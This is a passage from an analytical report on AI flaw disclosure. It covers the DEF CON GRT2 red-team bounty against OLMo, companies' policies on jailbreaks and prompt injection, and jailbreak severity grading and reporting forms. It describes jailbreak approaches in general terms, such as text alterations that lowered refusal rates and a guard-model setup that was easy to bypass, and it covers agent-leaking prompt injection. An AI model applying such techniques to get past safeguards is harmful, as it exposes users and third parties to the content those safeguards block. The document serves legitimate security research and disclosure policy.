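Over the two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, the conference's own report, gives a total of $7,850, divided among 48 people, or about one participant in ten. The $450 difference equals nine of the smallest awards. Late decisions could explain it, since at least one participant expected the panel to reconsider a report after the event.

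The panel had asked for statistical arguments but received mostly jailbreaks. A typical early report contained one prompt that got past the filter, and the panel sent it back because it demonstrated a known weakness instead of a systematic flaw. The panel could not accept such reports without defeating the purpose of the event, but rejecting nearly everything would have driven people away.

After half a day of judging, the panel changed the awards. It raised the payment tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the card, and created a $50 award for a single prompt that produced a violation. It then went back over all the earlier reports and paid more than 20 bounties, most of them for jailbreaks. At the end of the day it stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

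The $50 award was for newcomers who could find a bad answer but needed more time to build a case around it. However, someone with a working jailbreak could apply it to one harmful request after another and claim $50 each time. Ten such claims paid as much as one systematic report and took much less work. But McGregor and colleagues think the small award was worth having because it gave participants a sense of progress. They recommend that vendors recognise single examples but limit how many they pay for.

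The organisers also began to require at least 20 different prompts for the larger award. They began to insist on English too, because the panel had difficulty grading answers in Japanese and Korean. The language rule kept the work manageable but excluded any flaw that appears only in another language.

### The security engineer

McGregor and colleagues' paper calls the person who earned the most from GRT2 "the security engineer". He was at his first DEF CON and fairly new to language models. Farley writes in *Generative Red Team 2 Review* that he overslept on the first morning, missed the opening announcements and began by asking OLMo for things it should refuse. The laptops lent to participants logged him out every hour, so he submitted several reports from his phone.

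The panel replied to one of Farley's early reports by asking him to quote the part of the model card he was disputing and to compare the card's failure rate with the one he had observed. Farley went to the table to ask what a model card was, and later came back with nine more prompts and a failure rate. By closing time he had submitted six reports and won four $50 awards.

He spent that night on a jailbreak that altered the text of a request. He ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning. The panel reasonably wanted more, since 500 outputs from 20 prompts are much weaker evidence than outputs from 500 different prompts. On Saturday, staff of the UK AI Safety Institute helped him learn to run tests automatically. He also added data on which versions of the jailbreak worked and which did not, and the expanded submission earned him his first $500.

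The panel added his finding to the model card, warning that such alterations could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 per cent to between 66 and 72 per cent. That would roughly triple the share of malicious requests that OLMo did not refuse, from 10 per cent to about 30 per cent. A developer can act on this warning because it identifies a class of inputs and the size of the effect, and the rate can be measured again after a fix.

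Farley won another $500 for a report on requests for malicious code. Seven $50 awards and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work brought his total to $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. One of his last reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 awards and the later, stricter standard for jailbreaks. That is plausible, but the frequent personal feedback he received, the friend working alongside him or his chance meeting with a reviewer on the first evening might also have kept him going.

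### The policy researcher

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET and the "policy researcher" mentioned in the paper. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he says that he too began with a jailbreak and won a bounty for it. The second day's rules confused him because he did not see how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. An organiser referred him to the paper on coordinated flaw disclosure, and he concluded that he should attack the model card instead of the model.

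The card did not mention legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered the lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research and decided to test whether OLMo would mislead someone in the same way. He first got it to agree with common misconceptions about the law, but he had to read every answer closely to check that it was wrong. He then asked for help with laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo gave the bill a number and summarised it. Any summary of an imaginary bill is false, so he no longer needed legal knowledge to grade the answers. This makes the technique useful for collecting many examples quickly.

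He stopped at eight prompts because OLMo was slow to respond. The panel told him the report was close to earning the larger award but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more with different invented documents. The panel then added a warning to the card that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

Before the event, the panel had published a list of suggestions that included both of Shea-Blymyer's main ideas. AI Village had ranked six strategies from easy to hard. The first was to choose a use, such as medical advice or planning a scuba dive, and measure where the model was unsafe. The second was to take a case from the AI Incident Database and show how OLMo could cause it again. Finding systematic ways past the filter was fifth, with a warning that it would be difficult, but most participants started with it. In AI Village's *A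 series of firsts!*, another participant describes spending the weekend on a universal jailbreak and realising afterwards that there were probably easier violations to find elsewhere in the card.

The winning report's effect is less clear. The Allen Institute already had a document that disclaimed legal advice, but participants had not seen it, so Shea-Blymyer's finding was partly a discrepancy between two of the vendor's documents. He also found that OLMo invented legislation on request, which the new warning did not prevent. McGregor and colleagues argue that the change "substantially reduces the likelihood" of responsible users repeating the invented court cases of 2023. They offer no evidence that people who ask a chatbot for legal help read its model card first. The lawyers in the Avianca case would have needed to see the warning while using the chatbot.

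GRT2 thus rewarded narrowing the model card, an edit that a less honest vendor could use to stop a flaw from counting as one. The edit was useful here because the vendor announced it and gave the reason, so a customer choosing a model for a law firm could learn something from it. If a vendor made the same edit quietly after rejecting a report, the customer would learn much less and the reporter would have nothing left to dispute.

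### The work of reviewing reports

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to a small peer review. A judge has to read the argument, identify which claim in the model card it concerns, look at the prompts and outputs, and decide whether the numbers support the conclusion. According to CSET, the judges worked nonstop through the weekend and evaluated every report by hand. The panel did not publish its hours, so nobody can calculate the cost per report, but it was certainly higher than the bounties suggest.

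The panel coped by reviewing reports in stages. It began with quick checks, such as whether the alleged flaw mattered and whether the report contained more than one example, and examined the data only if a report passed. It returned most reports at the first stage, often with a standard reply, while later rejections were more specific.

Suppose a quick check takes five minutes and a full review takes two hours. Giving all 200 reports a full review would take 400 hours. If 150 fail the quick check, the total falls to about 117 hours. The saving at GRT2 was probably smaller, because reporters could resubmit reports that failed. Farley's first $500 report went through several rounds, and the panel spent time writing comments in each one. Those comments also turned weak reports into useful ones. A vendor that closed every report that failed the first check would have saved more time but probably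 lost both prizewinning reports.

Better tools would have reduced the work. The organisers had planned the event in three months and adapted software built for other purposes. The panel thought the software's greatest omission was that participants could not label each output as safe or unsafe. Participants instead had to describe their judgements in free text, which the panel had to check against the outputs. Automatic scoring was available but caused more confusion than it removed. Participants also had no examples of successful reports to copy, so the panel ended up running a help desk and answering the same questions repeatedly. Farley asked for an example of a good report at any future event, and the panel suggested a public list of accepted reports, which would also have reduced duplicates.

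The panel also wanted a reputation system. Bugcrowd's commercial clients can filter submissions by the sender's past success, and spot checks at GRT2 had found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. A record of such reports would help a busy vendor decide what to read first. But requiring a good record for entry could do harm by excluding newcomers. DEF CON Franklin notes that the top earner, Farley, had never heard of model evaluations before the event. He had reported website faults before, but that would have been little evidence that he could make a statistical case, and at first he could not.

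Before the 2023 contest, AI Village held a rehearsal at Howard University, where a few hundred submissions arrived in about an hour. Roughly one grader for every five participants was enough to keep up. One person could initially sort a submission, but final grades required several people. The organiser who wrote the AI Village recap could not grade some submissions because he lacked the cultural background to understand them.

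### Which system was at fault

While going through the reports, the panel discovered that when WildGuard flagged a request as harmful, the event's software sent the request back to OLMo with extra instructions to refuse. The panel had expected WildGuard to block such requests outright. OLMo did not always follow the instructions, which made the system easier to jailbreak than the panel had intended. Participants did not know how the two models were connected, and many of their reports were directly or indirectly about this setting.

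This is a strong argument for documenting complete systems, as coordinated flaw disclosure requires. Even if each component had performed as its developers described, the combination would still have been weaker than either description implied. The refusal rates in Farley's report were accurate for the system tested at DEF CON, but someone who installed OLMo and WildGuard with a guaranteed refusal might see different rates. The new line on the card therefore may not apply to other setups.

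The episode also shows how a large number of reports can reveal a common cause. No participant could have diagnosed the setting from outside, and a single jailbreak would not have made anyone look for it. The panel, however, could see many failures together and had access to the software. A vendor that judged and closed each report separately might have missed the common cause.

A more basic weakness of the card was that some of the evaluations behind its numbers were inaccurate. The organisers had assumed they were accurate and recognised the problem only later. AI Village wrote that faulty evaluations "could provide false assurances about model behavior". This undermines the part of the rubric that demanded stronger evidence from anyone who contradicted a published evaluation. Participants who followed the organisers' advice to avoid such contradictions may have left the least reliable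 numbers unchallenged. In an essay for the conference report, Cattell went further and wrote that public red teaming of an AI model was not yet possible, because the documentation was too fragmented and its evaluations were inadequate. He thought that GRT2 participants had made better tests for some security topics than the existing ones.

### Who can judge harm

Even with good data, the panel had to decide which outputs were harmful. Sometimes this depended on why the person was asking. A student and a criminal can ask the same chemical or security question, and refusing the student is also a failure. In other cases it depended on where the person lived, since certain depictions of religious figures are illegal or taboo in some places and celebrated in others. More examples do not settle these questions, because reviewers who disagree about whether an answer is harmful will calculate different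 failure rates from the same set of answers.

Numbers in the card did not settle them either. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the vendor should amend the card if a model refuses 95 per cent of toxic questions in general but only 90 per cent of those about left-handed people. Even if the gap is real, the vendor has to decide whether it matters, and someone could test countless other groups.

The panel could consult lawyers and other specialists, and its members used their own knowledge to answer questions such as whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel managed to judge every report partly because the participants were so alike. They were hackers, and they reported problems in areas they knew about. Doctors, teachers and tenants' advisers would have raised a wider range of problems, and the panel would have needed experts in each field.

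They conclude that a vendor unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider forbidding that use and training the model to refuse it. The choice between denylisting and allowlisting therefore matters in practice. GRT2 mainly used denylisting, since the panel excluded legal advice only after a participant had found it unsafe. Under allowlisting, the vendor, rather than the reporter, would have to collect the evidence and show that OLMo was safe for legal research before recommending it. Safety engineers already do something similar when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given purpose.

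Either list is hard to finish for a model with countless uses. In their earlier post on model cards, McGregor and colleagues suggest starting with uses that are both common and potentially harmful, and continuing until the two lists together cover most of what people are likely to do. That order is sensible, but the advice to forbid whatever the vendor cannot judge is riskier. A company could save money on experts by disclaiming medical or legal questions while millions of people kept asking them. The common use clause in coordinated flaw disclosure is meant to prevent this, but GRT2 did not test it.

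### Limits of the trial

The Allen Institute was an unusually cooperative vendor. It publishes its models openly, volunteered for the event, helped write a card that was meant to be proved wrong, and sent researchers to help people do so. It also had little to lose, since each amendment to the card showed that the event was working. The panel at GRT2 looked for ways to accept reports, but staff at a company with a commercial product might look for reasons to reject them, because the company would have to worry about customers, lawsuits and competitors.

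In-person help made a great difference. Farley, Shea-Blymyer and *A series of firsts!* each describe conversations that changed the writer's submissions, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without such conversations. An online reporting form would have to replace them with examples and written instructions. GRT2 offers no evidence that this would work, because the online instructions at the time left many people confused.

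The event had no comparison group, so it is unclear why reports improved over the weekend. The panel changed the awards, participants gained experience and discouraged people may have left, all at the same time. The organisers could have tested whether the two levels of award helped by randomly assigning participants to one set of rules or the other. Giving the same reports to two separate panels would also show how often judges agree, since it is not known whether a report that earned $500 on Saturday would have earned it from different judges.

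Most of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the event. Members of the vendor panel, AI Village's Cattell and a co-author of the disclosure framework helped write the paper. They are candid about what went wrong, and the first-person accounts confirm many of the details. But two of the three accounts are by prizewinners, and the third is by someone who also won a bounty. About nine in ten participants earned nothing, and they might have described the rules and the feedback differently.

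The trial also covered a narrow range of flaws. Before the event, AI Village had singled out bias as a very hard problem for which it had no solution. The vast majority of reports concerned the content filter. GRT2 therefore shows that hackers with no background in statistics can learn within two days to document a weakness in a filter. It provides much less evidence about disputes over fairness, where independent adjudication is most necessary according to the framework.

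Finally, the trial stopped when the panel changed the model card. The panel expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but its paper came too early to show whether they did. The framework also includes re-testing recognised flaws, which GRT2 did not try.

### The data and later events

AI Village had promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and answer. Dreadnode put a dataset of about 121,000 rows on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and last updated it in September 2024. The site's listing shows only six recent downloads. An outside team could use the dataset to check the refusal rates in the accepted reports or to see whether the panel rejected any good ones. The team would first have to decide which of the model's answers were harmful, because participants had no way to label them.

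Cattell announced a third event on 24 May 2025, according to AI Village's *Public-interest AI security*. Because the evaluations behind OLMo's card were faulty, participants in Generative Red Team 3 would attack the evaluations themselves. The event would include several models, each with its own card, and offer bounties to anyone who showed that a test was incomplete or wrong. Vendors could find these results easier to use, because they can add a corrected test to their routine checks without first having to interpret a written report.

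AI Village planned the event for DEF CON in August 2025 and later said it would run online "in about a month". The same notice was still on its programme page in June 2026, with no results. HackerOne's *DEF CON 33* summarises a talk CSET researchers gave at the 2025 conference on how differences in design make the results of different red teams hard to compare.

AI Village's published programme for August 2026 did not include a Generative Red Team. In one of its two competitions, autonomous agents attacked practice targets while their human builders watched, and in the other, people built tools to help AI models play Pokémon. The programme still covered flaw reporting in a poster session, where Shea-Blymyer and his CSET colleague Jessica Ji presented work on improving red-teaming reports.

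## What developers' disclosure policies accept

At DEF CON, the Allen Institute invited hackers to report anything that contradicted OLMo's model card. Someone who finds a similar flaw in a commercial product has to start with the company's disclosure policy, if it has one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 AI companies and found that fewer than one in five had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Those policies usually accepted reports of exposed data and usually excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic now run separate channels for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but most of these channels require researchers to keep their findings secret.

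### How 264 companies handle reports

Piao and colleagues chose their sample from product lists that Gartner, a technology research firm, maintains for corporate buyers. They did not rely on marketing because many companies advertise AI that does little in their products. They picked nine categories, ranging from model providers to coding assistants, and had 264 companies after removing duplicates. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in its security.txt file, which gives researchers instructions for reporting a weakness in a website, and then on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

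Researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies, or 36 per cent, not even an email address. About 40 per cent paid for valid reports and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. Another 21 companies offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI risks in their policies, although the share was 48 per cent among model providers.

The researchers extracted 422 passages about AI from those 48 policies and coded them by theme. To check that they were using the categories consistently, two of them coded the same 100 passages separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They also counted how often the policies put each type of problem in or out of scope:

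| Problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper also gives 17 per cent for hallucination, but one company in seven is 14 per cent. The counts are so small that the share would have doubled if one more of the seven had accepted reports of hallucination. The percentages also exclude every company whose policy did not address the problem.

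The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. When a policy defined a problem by the damage to the company's systems, such as access to another customer's data, the problem was in scope in 29 of 32 cases. Problems defined by the attacker's method or by the content of an answer were in scope less often. A researcher who uses prompt injection to read a stranger's files would therefore do better to report the exposed files before the injection. Someone who finds that a chatbot invents court decisions can't point to damage of this kind, because no system has lost any data.

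Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies told researchers how to report AI problems. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports, 29 added AI to their existing rules, and eight kept AI problems out of the main programme but offered another route, such as an email address. The 115 "silent" companies accepted security reports without mentioning AI. The 103 "restrictive" companies included seven that explicitly refused AI reports and the 96 with no reporting channel. The label "restrictive" is somewhat misleading, because a start-up that has never written a policy hasn't necessarily decided to reject reports.

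### Comparing the policies with incidents and research

To compare the policies with real harms, the researchers took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to the end of 2024, and linked 320 of them to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation another 15 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about these kinds of content. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) each accounted for less than 10 per cent of incidents, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft emphasised them in their policies.

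The researchers also looked at academic papers, 260 according to their abstract and 359 according to their methods section. More than half concerned technical attacks on models, so academic priorities were closer to the companies' than to the pattern of incidents. This is partly because the papers came from four computer security conferences. The incident data have the opposite bias, since journalists write about offensive chatbots, but a company may never announce that someone copied its model, or even find out. The gap between 41 per cent of incidents and 5 per cent of companies is suggestive, but the percentages measure different things, and a company can't use them to predict how many content reports to expect.

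Companies also seemed slow to update their policies. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first companies in the sample to put such attacks explicitly in scope, in 2023. Companies may have accepted reports of these attacks earlier under general security terms. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run commands, even though its policy did not mention AI.

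A study of written policies can miss this kind of acceptance and can also make a company look more responsive than it is. A published promise to investigate does not show that anyone reads the reports, judges them fairly or fixes the flaws. The researchers could not see the rules of ten invitation-only programmes or measure the companies' own testing. Submitting comparable reports to many companies and recording what each one did would be a better test of practice.

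### The largest developers in late 2026

The study's data end in August 2025, when OpenAI was among the eight companies that offered only an alternative route for AI problems. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. For example, researchers can report hostile text that makes a user's agent leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time.

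With this threshold, analysts don't have to argue about rare failures, but it excludes some serious ones. An attack that works one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an attacker who puts hostile text on a popular web page may get thousands of attempts.

Jailbreaks are outside the normal scope of OpenAI's programme. OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but it excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for security vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that an exceptional critical finding can earn a base award of up to $100,000, with bonuses for high-quality reports and for researchers in a loyalty scheme.

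OpenAI can also issue CVE IDs for its own products, but OpenAI (2025) describes its disclosure policy as covering technical security vulnerabilities. A report about harmful answers is therefore unlikely to appear in the public CVE catalogue.

Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 version of the policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them instead. The disclosure terms for ordinary vulnerabilities are fairly generous. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, but the company supports their right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

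Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program pays $500 to $30,000 for reports of problems such as data theft, model theft and "rogue actions", according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. The program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The exclusion of prompt injection is probably narrower than it sounds. Google's earlier criteria, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, covered injections that secretly changed a victim's account, and the same attack might now qualify as a rogue action.

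Google asks people to report content problems through its products' feedback tools. For vulnerabilities, it has kept its usual practice of coordinated disclosure, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content. Meta was among the nine most encouraging companies in the 2025 study, so a company can welcome AI security reports and still reject reports of these problems. SpaceXAI directs model issues to a safety email address, outside its bounty programme.

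Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They have reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but also stand to benefit from better terms for researchers.

### Secret and open channels for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty a permanent private programme in July and doubled the main reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a similar arrangement on HackerOne. Anthropic also has a much more open channel, launched for its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

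| | OpenAI, biological | Anthropic, biological | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | The agreement covers all findings | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed after coordinating the timing |
| Telling other developers | No stated permission | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |

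The two biological programmes specify questions that the model must be made to answer. In an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer five safety questions in a new chat without setting off moderation. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and free access to a version of its latest model and safeguards. It then grades the answers for detail and accuracy using an internal rubric and decides at its discretion whether to pay. Participants therefore don't know how good the answers must be.

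Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the confidentiality terms, which, unlike an ordinary embargo, have no obvious end. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the other companies. They call this legally ambiguous, although Anthropic's wording seems clear enough, since it forbids disclosing a jailbreak "outside of the Program" without consent. They argue that such agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

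There is a good case for some secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak before a fix would give it to anyone who wanted to build a weapon, and the exact prompts could remain dangerous after the fix if they worked on other models. But this doesn't justify stopping researchers from privately warning another developer, or from saying after a fix that a serious jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would preserve most of the protection while allowing both. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret, but researchers could publish a general account after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies.

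They also overstate the problem by claiming that a researcher who can't or won't join a private programme has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. Anthropic's public policy provides an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. In a 2024 version of its bounty rules, OpenAI similarly directed model problems to an unpaid feedback form and promised legal protection for research that followed its policy. These routes lack a reward and a published standard for judging the report.

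Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic chose such different terms for cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it could handle such reports. The timing fits this explanation, but the risks also differ. Security researchers have exchanged information about software weaknesses for decades, and a company can patch a program once it knows how an attack works, but nobody can patch the human body in the same way. That could justify stricter rules for biological details, though not permanent ones.

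### How Anthropic grades a cyber jailbreak

When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service, it published a draft framework called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The framework is meant to let developers and governments compare jailbreaks on the same scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies that worked on it.

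An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have, and breadth is how many tasks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but can't lower it. It can do so, for example, when no fix is likely soon or when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical weakness in widely used software. The rule is a useful restraint on a company that grades its own failures, although the company still chooses the initial scores.

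Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December of that year, when no other tool could, would have been serious because it gave attackers something new. If a jailbreak got a current model to find the same vulnerability, it would score CJS-0, since every security scanner already detects it.

A CJS score measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, not whether the model has a flaw. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should block breaches Anthropic's policy even if the result is harmless, so it can count as a flaw under that policy and still score CJS-0. The distinction matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block some harmless requests as a margin of safety. Getting one of those requests past the filters shows that the safeguard failed but may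 give an attacker nothing useful.

Scores on the scale also depend on when the jailbreak is assessed. As other tools improve, a jailbreak can become less severe without any fix. Its discoverability score can rise, because a technique gets the full score once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This scoring makes sense as a measure of urgency but would be a poor basis for bounties, since a researcher who kept a jailbreak confidential could earn less than one who had posted it online. Anthropic's cyber channel avoids this problem for now because it doesn't pay for reports.

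### The case for excluding jailbreaks and other content flaws

In a passage quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI argued in 2023 that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that solving them often takes substantial research. A jailbreak may exploit something the model learned from billions of examples, and blocking one version may leave many others working.

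This is a fair description of the model but not of the filters around it, which a company can update much faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree in practice, since both pay for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI also makes an exception for flaws with discrete remedies, which concedes that at least some content problems can be fixed. A flaw with no immediate fix can still be worth reporting, because the developer can warn customers or restrict a dangerous use.

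Only two companies in the 2025 study gave the lack of a patch as a reason for excluding an AI problem. More said that the problem had too little demonstrable impact (eight companies) or was expected behaviour (seven). Google, for example, argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but not one that produces instructions for a weapon, because the user can then attack other people. The argument also doesn't apply to hallucinations, which can mislead users who never tried to get past a safeguard.

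Google also argues that content problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which it thinks a bounty programme is badly suited to provide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the company wants people to use the reporting tools in its products instead. Those tools can help Google count common complaints about bias or false answers across many users, which is better evidence of a systematic flaw than a few rewarded examples. The tools work less well for a serious jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and could label an answer as unsafe, but they could not describe a method that worked across many requests, and they got no acknowledgement.

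Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content flaws through dedicated safety channels and let outside researchers study the data, though they do not argue for adding these flaws to bounty programmes. This approach seems right for most bias and misinformation, where one report proves little. Paying for individual reports makes more sense for jailbreaks that meet a demanding, published standard.

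The volume of reports is a concern even for companies that want to receive them. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) covers Google's freeze on its bounty for open-source software amid complaints from technology companies about large numbers of poorly researched, AI-generated reports. Those reports concerned ordinary software bugs. A bounty for every jailbreak could attract even more reports, since anyone with a chatbot account can get a bad answer. The short-lived $50 award for single jailbreaks at DEF CON had the same weakness.

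Companies can limit the volume of reports without excluding a whole category. OpenAI requires attacks on agents to work at least half the time, both biological bounties require a jailbreak to work across a set of questions, and the CJS scale sets aside jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new. Anthropic's main bounty closes AI-written reports that the sender has not validated with a working demonstration. These rules shift some of the checking to the reporter, but they favour researchers with time and technical skill. They would probably screen out a lawyer or nurse who had noticed a dangerous pattern of answers but could not build a test for it.

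## Twelve reporting forms compared, and one built to connect them

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it on several forms that ask for different information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They then built FLARE-AI, a website where a reporter can prepare one report for many recipients, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

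### How the 12 systems differ

Four of the forms belong to AI developers, two to OpenAI and one each to Google and Anthropic. Three belong to the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. MITRE is a US non-profit whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI systems. The other five come from the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AIAAIC collection of AI controversies, Mozilla's AI bug bounty 0DIN, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's framework is not yet a public form, although some governments, including the Dutch, use it internally.

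The researchers chose the reporting systems that people in the field discuss most, so their results may not hold for lesser-known ones. They examined most of these systems in the second half of 2025, before OpenAI opened its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks.

Only three of the 12 forms, those from Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, accept anonymous reports. Nine offer some way to make a reported problem public, and eight have a stated process for sharing reports or coordinating with other bodies. Those eight include forms from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even though the researchers found little sign that developers share reports with competitors. A company's process can cover government agencies without covering competitors.

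The number of fields (boxes or menus to fill in) ranges from seven on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. The researchers also checked each form against a list of nearly 30 kinds of information, such as how severe a flaw is and how to reproduce it. The table gives ranges for forms in which some fields appear only after certain answers.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
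|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

Forms with more fields don't always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form has seven fields and covers 11 kinds, while the AI Incident Database's has 19 fields and covers nine. FLARE-AI covers the most, but a high score was almost guaranteed because its designers wrote the list of kinds used in the comparison and had studied what the other forms left out.

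### Five problems

Many AI researchers did not know where to send a report. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem, and some researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. The researchers think this confusion leads some people to post jailbreaks on social media.

People who find a form may still be unable to tell whether it covers the flaw they found. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. Organisations also use different lists of harms. AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own, so they can file the same event under different headings, which makes their records hard to combine.

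Forms often omit details that recipients need for triage. Developers want to know the exact model version and the reporter's location, since local law may affect what developers have to do. Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public, because instructions circulating on social media call for a faster response than a method known only to its finder. Of the 12 forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about this.

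The lack of coordination creates repetitive work. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, which announced FLARE-AI's launch, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Organisations that share reports have no common machine-readable format, so someone may have to reinterpret each report before adding it to another system.

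Of the forms compared, only the AI Incident Database's gives guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, although Google directs researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

### The consultation

Between June and August 2025, the team showed early versions of FLARE-AI to the 49 experts and asked what to add, remove or reword. The experts included 14 academics, the largest group, and nine people who worked for AI developers. Security researchers also tried the prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

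In one of the smaller resulting changes, the designers renamed the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations" because the old label sounded as though reporters were admitting to violations themselves. They also split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society, because academics had pointed out that a chatbot's excessive flattery may do little damage in one conversation but a great deal across millions.

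None of the 32 organisations represents doctors, lawyers or ordinary users, and most are North American or European. Several co-authors work for organisations that could receive reports, including CERT/CC and Google. The designers were therefore well placed to learn what recipients want, but the consultation was not an independent assessment of the form.

### Filling in a report

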